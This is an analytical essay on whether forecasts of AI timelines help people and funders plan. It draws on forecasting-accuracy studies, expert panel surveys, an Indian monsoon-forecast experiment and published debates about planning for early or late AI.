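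They rounded each forecast to match the ways officials express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we assess" indicate only that something is more likely than not, which divides the probability scale in two. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and the official list of terms from "remote" to "almost certain" divides it into seven. Each kind of rounding made the forecasts less accurate on average. This held across different scoring rules, for long and short time horizons, and for a broad range of forecasters, not only the highly educated or numerate.

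To estimate roughly how much rounding might reduce accuracy, suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and someone replaces each with the midpoint of its category.

| | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.167 |
| Seven categories | 0.168 |
| Three categories | 0.176 |
| Two categories | 0.188 |

On these assumptions, moving from two categories to seven achieves most of the possible improvement. An organisation that now writes "we assess" would gain a lot from adopting seven well-defined phrases, and only a little more from switching to percentages.

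But the average obscures the cases where precision matters most. Rounding a 1% forecast into the lowest of seven equal categories turns it into about 7%, which multiplies the expected harm by about seven. In correspondence published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. His co-author Barbara Mellers accepted that false precision can be a concern, but said that rounding discards the most information from the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

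The study's 888,328 forecasts covered only 380 questions. The number of questions is a better guide to how much the study can establish, because thousands of forecasts about the same North Korean test are all scored against one outcome. The participants were volunteers who had each made at least 25 forecasts in a year, and the organisers had to write every question so that they could later determine the answer. The study is good evidence that a careful person's 30% means something different from her 40% on questions of this kind, which is the distinction the funder needs, but it can't show that her 0.3% differs meaningfully from her 0.4% on a question about 2100.

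### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Forecasts of AI milestones now have a short record, and several were too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute cites its September 2025 finding that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), and QuALITY (understanding of long passages).

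The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question from the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours.

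| | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left. To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the time horizon would have had to double about every seven months, but it had doubled in under three weeks. A single new model can produce a jump like that, so it doesn't establish a new rate of progress, but the experts had left little room for such jumps in their forecasts.

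Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. In December 2024, the forecasting group Sage surveyed people about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. One participant later checked her answers and found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Raising all her forecasts on the assumption that experts underestimate AI would have made her benchmark forecasts worse.

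Superforecasters and experts on the panel have both raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. One increase doesn't show that the panellists are reacting too slowly to new evidence, but continued increases in every survey would.

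The experts also disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in the panel's forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts, and found that each accounted for about half. A funder who adopts one expert's forecast therefore ignores about half of the panel's uncertainty. Most of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. The panel's low forecasts for time horizons count slightly in the leaders' favour, but they have money at stake in being believed, and nobody has scored them on the same questions.

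The panel's best-known forecast is harder to interpret because the question asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and they might take years to agree. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist by 2100. If it did, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050 and a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. To qualify, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

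Questions about what a panel will conclude are easy to misread. Suppose every panellist thinks there is a 40% chance of rapid progress and a 60% chance of slow progress, and each will later vote for whichever description fits best. If progress turns out to be slow, perhaps nobody will vote for "rapid". A panellist who predicts that 30% of the panel will vote "rapid" is forecasting votes, and her probability of rapid progress may be quite different. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers pointed out an error involving a question of this type. Those who write such questions and those who use the answers need to be sure whether a figure is a share of votes or a probability.

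Forecasts of transformative AI have no track record yet, so the best available check is how stable they are. Kokotajlo's median for roughly similar milestones slipped from 2027 to late 2029, then moved back to mid 2028. He is right to revise his forecasts when he sees new evidence. But someone following his median to decide on a project that only makes sense if transformative AI arrives before 2029 would have changed her mind twice, and might do so again.

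### Farmers who received a forecast

None of this research shows whether people make better decisions when they have a forecast. The clearest evidence on that question comes from Indian farmers, who have to choose their crops before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An early monsoon gives them a longer growing season, so they can plant cash crops such as cotton, but they do better with cheaper subsistence crops if it arrives late.

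Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, randomly divided 250 villages in the state of Telangana into three groups. One group received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival at least a month ahead, another received insurance, and the third received neither. Even within a village, optimistic farmers expected rain about two and a half weeks earlier than pessimistic ones.

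The forecast of an average year was bad news for the third of farmers who had been too optimistic and good news for the third who had been too pessimistic, so the researchers could observe both reactions in a single season. The table compares each group with farmers who had the same expectations but received no forecast.

| | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | +15% |
| Spending on farming | −10% | +34% |
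| Crop production | −27% | +22% |

The farmers who received bad news earned less from their crops, but they were 36% more likely than similar farmers without a forecast to run another business, their business profits were 47% higher, and they halved their debts. Their net savings rose by more than $560 each, over a tenth of their income, so farm profits alone would give a misleading picture of the forecast's effect on them. The farmers who received good news produced more but didn't clearly earn more on average.

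Insurance led optimistic farmers to invest more, whereas a forecast would have led them to cut back. Insurance protects against losses but gives no information about which losses are likely, so a planner who has prepared for AI arriving at any date may still gain from knowing which date is more probable. The farmers were willing to pay about as much for the forecast as for insurance that paid out around 20% of average crop revenue if the monsoon was late.

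The experiment covered one season in one state, and Aitken and colleagues explain why adding more villages would not remove that limitation. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and the flood doesn't come, a trial with a million farmers would precisely measure the cost of their precautions, but not the much larger losses that the precautions would usually have prevented. Only repeated trials in different years could measure both.

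In 2025 the Indian government sent Aitken and colleagues' forecasts to about 38 million farmers. The monsoon reached mainland India eight days early that year and then stalled for more than two weeks, a dry spell that the forecasts predicted well. *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms* reports a government telephone survey in two states, in which between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have changed their plans anyway.

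Aitken and colleagues required any forecast they sent to be more accurate than what a farmer could infer from past years and the fact that the rains had not yet begun. At longer ranges, the AI weather models met this standard only when the team combined them with historical rainfall data. Planners could hold people who forecast AI to the same standard. An expert's prediction of a time horizon is worth paying for only if it is more accurate than a line drawn through METR's past results, which anyone can draw for free.

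The farming evidence supports private forecasts better than public ones. Aitken and colleagues assume that each farmer's decisions affect only his own payoff, so Good's theorem applies to every farmer separately. In practice, farmers hire workers from the same villages. In *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2014) found that after a forecast of good weather, fewer labourers leave to look for work elsewhere, so wages at planting time can fall. If the forecast is wrong, too many workers compete for work on a poor harvest, and their wages fall further than they would have without the forecast. On average the forecasts still put workers where they were more useful, but they made wages less stable.

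The overall effect may still be large and positive. Allowing for changes in wages and migration, Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) estimated in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* that accurate forecasts across India would be worth tens of billions of rupees to farmers and wage workers together. However, farmers mostly affect one another through wages and prices, and no farmer gains by harvesting first. An experiment that gave AI forecasts to a few hundred small charities would resemble the trial in Telangana, and could show whether the charities chose better projects, but not what two leading laboratories would do with the same forecasts.

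## Whether better AI timelines change anyone's plans

A monsoon forecast helped farmers in Telangana because they were about to choose a crop, and the right choice depended on when the rains came. People who plan around AI disagree about whether better timelines would help them in the same way. Some have changed careers because of an AI timeline. Others think a good plan shouldn't depend on one, or that the dates are too uncertain for a better estimate to help.

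### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of trying to settle whether AI timelines are short or long. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published the essay in March 2026. Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that hardly any of the others see things more clearly than they do.

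His second reason is that even forecasters known for short timelines give wide ranges of dates. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord converts this forecast into a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

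Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to pick whichever date they like from the credible range, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The second is to wait until the date is clear, by which time only crude responses will be possible.

Two forecasters can both give wide ranges for AI timelines and still disagree about probabilities that many decisions depend on. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Kokotajlo's distribution is also wide, but he gave at least a 50% chance of arrival within five years, while Ord gives about 20%, though their milestones differ somewhat.

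Ord recommends hedging against early AI by putting more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety do plenty and may even be betting on early arrival. One reader disagreed about the safety field, arguing that it does too little to delay AI and too much research that could help only if AI comes late.

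Planning for late AI also means planning for a different world. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, and today's leading AI companies may no longer lead. Ord's example is US controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Their designers knew the controls might push China to build its own chip industry, but they were thinking about short timelines. By 2035 China will have had 13 years to build one. Ord therefore suggests that people who take late arrival seriously spend less time on daily news about who is ahead and make fewer compromises to please those now in power.

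### A book that takes five years

Ord considers someone deciding whether to write a book. He allows about five years for the author to plan, sell, write and publish it, and for it to have an effect. If the book is worth 10 when it appears in time and nothing when transformative AI arrives first, a 1-in-5 chance of transformative AI within five years gives it an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The author might well regret having started, but the book's expected value is still 80% of what it would be if AI were no concern.

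Whether losing a fifth matters depends on what else the author could do. Suppose the alternative is a quick project that will pay off before AI arrives, whatever the date. The more valuable the book is compared with that project, the higher the chance of early AI has to be before the author should drop it:

| Value of the book if it is in time | Write it if the chance of AI within five years is below |
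|---|---|
| 1.25 times the quick project | 20% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 67% |
| 5 times | 80% |

Ord thinks that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. An author for whom writing a book is that much better than the alternatives should write it whether the chance of AI taking over all of AI research within five years is 20%, as Ord estimates, or 50%, as another reader of his essay does. Better timelines would matter mainly to people whose options are close in value. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time after allowing for AI, but he has no data on how people's options compare.

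Toby Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future, because he thought AI might arrive too soon for the book to help. He now meets many people who tell him it inspired them to work on those threats. His experience suggests that fear of short timelines can nearly stop a good project, but authors whose books failed or came too late are less likely to tell such stories.

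The 80% figure leaves out a factor that Ord raises. Relatively few people work on AI safety and governance now, and more probably will later, so direct work may achieve more today than the same work would in five years. Suppose that, before accounting for this, the book is worth 8 and the quick project is worth 6. If the shortage of people makes work done now 50% more valuable, the quick project is worth 9 and the author should choose it. Ord says this effect is sometimes larger than the loss from being too late.

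### How leverage can outweigh probability

The reader who gave the 50% figure accepted much of Ord's essay but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The reader reasoned that if AI comes soon, few people will have prepared for it, the danger will be greater, and today's plans will still fit the world when it arrives. The reader also thought that work aimed at early AI would be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late AI would be if AI came early.

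These are claims about *leverage*, a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline turns out to be right. Leverage can outweigh probability, as in the example of the funder's two projects. With a credence of 0.3 in early AI, she chose the slow project. Suppose she learns that hardly anyone else is preparing for early AI, so the quick project would be worth 20 instead of 10 if AI comes early. Its expected value becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8, compared with 7 for the slow project. She should switch, even though she still thinks late AI is more than twice as likely.

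Two months before Ord's essay, Forethought published William MacAskill and Mia Taylor's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which challenges the claim that short timelines have more leverage. They accept that early AI is more neglected and more dangerous, but argue that people will have more resources if AI comes later. They report that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Nine years of growth at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5.

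Their less familiar argument is that preventing an AI takeover achieves much less if a handful of people would then seize control of the world's resources. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of reaching a near-best future if AI doesn't take over. They each multiplied four probabilities: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values end up in charge, and that those people don't go wrong as they work out and combine their values.

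| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the 2035 figure is still much higher.) Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 according to Taylor's figures, and 54% more according to MacAskill's. Someone who could reduce the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there.

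If we treat the funder's projects as ways of preventing a takeover, we can raise all her payoffs for late AI by these percentages. The dates don't match hers exactly, so this is only a rough illustration.

| | Break-even probability of early AI | Better project at a credence of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.375 | Slow |
| Quick project pays 20 if AI is early | 0.23 | Quick |
| The same, with late payoffs 29% higher | 0.28 | Quick |
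| The same, with late payoffs 54% higher | 0.32 | Slow |

The funder's credence is 0.3 in every row, but she would choose the quick project if she accepted Taylor's view of what success is worth, and the slow one if she accepted MacAskill's. She couldn't determine which view is right by learning more about when AI will arrive.

MacAskill and Taylor don't claim to have settled that either. They call many of their inputs guesses, and say that short timelines could have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on another day. Their figures fall after 2035 mainly because they expect China to have more influence over AI by then, which they think would make the future worse. Readers who doubt either step can reject the ranking. But anyone who says short timelines have more leverage still has to consider how good the future would be after a success, as well as how much risk their work would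 remove.

MacAskill and Taylor's advice depends on what a person can contribute. They think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines. They suggest that funders focus on timelines closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively before the end of 2027, and funders may later be able to hire AI systems as researchers. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, they tentatively suggest planning for about 2045.

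They also agree in part that preparing for early AI is useful even if AI comes late, since researchers who gather to work on urgent problems can later move on to other problems. But some work can't wait. For example, an AI safety community in China would take years to build, and a politician who might hold national office in 2040 needs supporters while running for state office.

### Plans that don't depend on timelines

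Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that most timeline updates shouldn't affect what people do. In her view, it had been clear for at least two years that an AI catastrophe was likely enough and near enough that it was time to work on solutions. Her solution is an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She thinks a plan is probably wrong if every new forecast changes it.

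She had also seen people harm their own work by following timelines. They gave up projects that might have had their greatest effect in 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse, because they treated the median date as a deadline after which nothing counted. Suppose a project does 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and 4 in its fourth, and AI arrives after three years. The project will have done 6 units of good. Someone who dropped it at the start, searched for six months and then did 2 units a year would have done 5.

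Elmore's argument agrees with the value-of-information test, since a forecast that can't change a decision is worth nothing to the person making it. But the test is whether a plan is the *best* option at every plausible date, and she mostly argues that hers would be useful at all of them. The compromise project considered earlier would have done the funder some good whenever AI arrived, but it was not her best choice at any probability. To show that a campaign for a pause needs no timelines, Elmore would have to compare it with the alternatives at each date. If AI is thirty years away, for example, early warnings might damage credibility that campaigners will need later.

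Elmore conceded that a good estimate can be worth making, both for planning and for outreach. One person who replied to her agreed that people fixate on medians, but denied that everyone who matters already knows enough to act. This person argued that many officials who could make the most important decisions don't expect dramatic AI within a decade, and that forecasts backed by data have persuaded some of them to pay attention. Elmore answered that timelines make people panic and lead them to argue about the forecast instead of the danger. They disagreed mostly about persuasion, and a forecast could help Elmore convince a senator even if she had no use for it in her own decisions.

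A policy researcher at OpenAI had made a similar case in 2022. The researcher thought that planning for AI in one year would differ from planning for it in a hundred, but that within a more realistic range most of the work is the same. On this view, companies need better ways to assess risk whatever the date, and governments need competent staff and serious regulation. The researcher's team had been confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this hadn't helped it prepare very much, because it still had to study the particular systems once they existed.

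A commenter offered exceptions that involve large sums. If the estimated chance of powerful AI within ten years doubles, that can justify spending twice as much on a measure that is useful only if AI arrives by then. And a technology that needs 30 years to have its effect loses more than half its value if there is a 50% chance that AI will make it irrelevant within 20 years. The researcher conceded that spending on this scale could be more sensitive to timelines than the policy work.

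### When the best plans diverge

The sharpest exchange about robust plans followed *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes as titotal. The critique fits two curves to METR's 11 measurements of AI time horizons. Both match the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other reaches a few months. Titotal drew six curves that someone could plausibly defend, in which AI overtakes human programmers in under a year, in ten years, or never.

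Titotal was most worried that people were making life decisions based on such models. At the end of the critique, titotal advises them to find plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid doing anything that would backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong.

Lifland, whose model was the main target, replied that he basically agreed about avoiding actions that would backfire if AI came late. But he thought the advice was hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely different dates are. Saving for retirement is sensible if AI has a 10% chance of making savings worthless, but less so if the chance is 90%. Another commenter, Ben West, asked which better models people should use. Gregory Lewis suggested consulting many, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the *AI 2027* model little weight.

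*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by a critic who works on AI governance, accepts titotal's technical points but doubts that good robust plans exist in that field. Someone who expects AI within a few years might join a state government or ally with the current administration. Someone who expects it in 30 years might first build up expertise in industry or a federal agency. The critic thinks a person who tries to do both will probably do badly either way, and uses the economists' term "corner solution" for a best choice that lies at one extreme.

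These invented payoffs show what the disagreement turns on:

| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Join a state government now | 10 | 2 |
| Spend a decade building expertise | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed career, if little carries over | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed career, if most skills carry over | 7 | 7 |

If few skills carry over, the mixed career is never the best choice. Joining the state government is better when the chance of early AI is above 44%, and building expertise is better when it is below, so even a rough forecast could be enough to choose between them. If most skills carry over, the mixed career is best whenever the chance is between 30% and 62.5%, so a forecast that rose from 40% to 55% would be no reason to change plans.

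So titotal needs to show that people can find plans that come close to the best one for every plausible date. The critic needs to show that such compromises are much worse than the best plan, and that people can use available forecasts to decide which extreme to choose. The second part is difficult if five of titotal's six curves are all still plausible, because they give very different dates. The sixth is no longer plausible because it showed AI overtaking human programmers by mid 2026.

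The critic also points out that most people do nothing to prepare, which is a bet that AI will come late. The critic accepts that people who prepare too soon could lose credibility or seriously damage their careers, but thinks that failing to prepare for early AI could do more harm, because it could leave people exposed to mass unemployment or worse. This comparison exaggerates the stakes for one person, who should count only the difference her own preparations would make. The critic defends people who have changed careers, saved more, or put off doctorates, house purchases and children, arguing that none of this does irreversible damage. I doubt that is true of putting off children, since some people who wait a few years will no longer be able to have them.

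Corner solutions are less of a problem for a whole community, because its members can specialise. Small errors in timelines hardly matter to a funder that diversifies, although large ones still do. Suppose the good done by preparing for either early or late AI rises with the square root of the money spent, so that each extra grant achieves less than the one before. A community that gives early AI a 30% chance should then spend 16% of its budget preparing for it. If the right figure was 40%, it should have spent 31%, but it would still do over 98% of the good it could have done. If it believed 10% when the right figure was 50%, it would do 22% less good than it could have.

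### What $100 million of forecasting has achieved

In 2026 Marcus Abramov argued that effective altruists should stop paying for forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the website Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on prediction markets. By his estimate, effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting platforms, research and tools without tangible gains. Donors to other causes could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity. His main theory was that forecasting had kept its funding because it had become part of effective altruist culture. He also warned that forecasting is an enjoyable game that makes players feel productive when they aren't.

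Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied with examples. He also said that much of the institute's influence was confidential, including its work on AI companies' policies for handling more dangerous models. The table sorts his main examples by what the public evidence supports.

| | Did people use or cite the forecasts? | Did a decision change? | Did it improve? |
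|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report and major newspapers | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Briefings for US and UK government agencies | They heard them | Details confidential | No evidence |
| AI companies' safety policies | Rosenberg says so | Rosenberg believes so, details confidential | No public evidence |
| A large funder's call for better AI benchmarks | Yes, in its public announcement | Partly, by Rosenberg's account | Nobody has measured it |

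The strongest example of forecasts changing plans involves AI benchmarks. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. The funder, Coefficient Giving, then invited proposals for better benchmarks, and Rosenberg says the institute learned that its work had played a part. Showing that the forecasts led to a better decision would require comparing the resulting benchmarks with whatever the money would otherwise have paid for.

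Forecasts that influence plans can also do harm. One critic thought that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made AI companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work for AI companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. Their agreement reduces the worry about conflicting forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are right.

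Rosenberg has an obvious interest in the answer, as Abramov pointed out and Rosenberg openly acknowledged. He admitted that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and said he was unsure whether forecasting research would achieve enough in future. He thought it should be compared with think tanks, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. The institute shows its funders confidential details, so they can judge its influence better than the public can. An independent evaluator with the same access could check whether the decisions would have been different without the forecasts.

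Abramov's comparison with hens and malaria sets a demanding standard, because a small improvement to a very large budget would be valuable but very hard to detect. A researcher involved in a platform for social science forecasts was confident they could name organisations interested in forecasts that together spend over $100 billion a year. If forecasts made that spending 0.1% more effective for a single year, the gain would match the entire $100 million. Abramov replied that people are very bad at estimating small percentages. His objection is reasonable, because nobody has measured that 0.1%, and the researcher expected most of these organisations to do nothing substantial with the forecasts.

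*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded* answers Abramov with an example from US elections. It claims that betting markets now beat the best-known polling averages, and that their accuracy will help Democrats direct money to the closest congressional races, which could be worth millions of dollars. A reader asked why Republicans wouldn't benefit just as much. If both parties move their money to the same races, much of the advantage cancels out, as it did when both racing laboratories obtained the same forecast.

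### The cost in time and attention

Forecasting also takes people away from other work. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities about AI. One critic objected that a person could predict everything about AI without making it any safer. The critic feared that the prize would draw researchers away from looking for solutions, and noted that a cheap way to make AI safe would also change the fund's probabilities.

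One reader replied that the information could be very valuable to this fund, which might move almost all its spending to AI if it became convinced that the danger was high. Both arguments can be right. Suppose the fund gave $100 million a year and had a 5% chance of moving half of it to grants that did twice as much good. The expected gain in the first year would be worth $2.5 million, which is $1 million more than the prize. The prize would then be worthwhile unless the work that researchers set aside to compete for it was worth more than that $1 million. These figures are invented, and the value of that other work is the hardest part to estimate.

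The OpenAI policy researcher thought that the value of additional work on timelines had already fallen, because earlier surveys and reports had shown that many experts took the possibility of human-level AI this century seriously, and another survey was unlikely to persuade those who still doubted it. The researcher asked for examples of people who had sensibly changed their plans because of later work on timelines. There are now examples of people changing their plans, but it is harder to say whether the changes were sensible. One student on a four-year leave from a master's degree probably won't go back, having concluded that it is better to start helping now, even if less prepared. Someone who heard Ord give his essay as a talk said it might have sped up their thinking about a major life decision, although his message was to trust no single date.

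### Decision-makers who ignore forecasts

Even accurate forecasts can fail to affect government decisions because ministers and officials don't use them, according to a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting. Some ministers the adviser worked with couldn't read a graph properly, and a minister's office would probably send back a briefing that contained a raw percentage as too technical. The adviser also asked dozens of officials about large forecasting reports. Most laughed and said they had no time to read them, and others had never heard of the platforms that produced the forecasts.

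The adviser also thinks forecasters answer the wrong questions. They spend weeks defining an event precisely, while senior officials are still working out which events to worry about. People who built AI forecasting tools told the adviser that their users wanted help choosing questions more than they wanted probabilities. The Indian farmers, by contrast, already knew they needed to predict the monsoon. A government that doesn't know which decisions about AI it will face can't easily say which forecast would help.

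The adviser says that many effective altruist groups promote forecasting and enjoy reading forecasts and entering tournaments, but that they too rarely change their decisions as a result. Exceptions include an animal welfare fund that forecasts the outcomes of its grants. The adviser also has a stake in this dispute, having struggled to raise money for training officials while donors paid for platforms and research.

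The adviser has found numbers most useful for revealing disagreements. Two officials who both say that something "could" happen may find, once they write down probabilities, that they are 40 percentage points apart. They can then discuss why, and may discover a risk that one of them had missed. This takes a few minutes and needs no platform or superforecasters. A department could test it by having half its teams, chosen at random, write down their probabilities before major decisions, then counting how often each half changed its plans. Finding out whether the changes were improvements would take longer.
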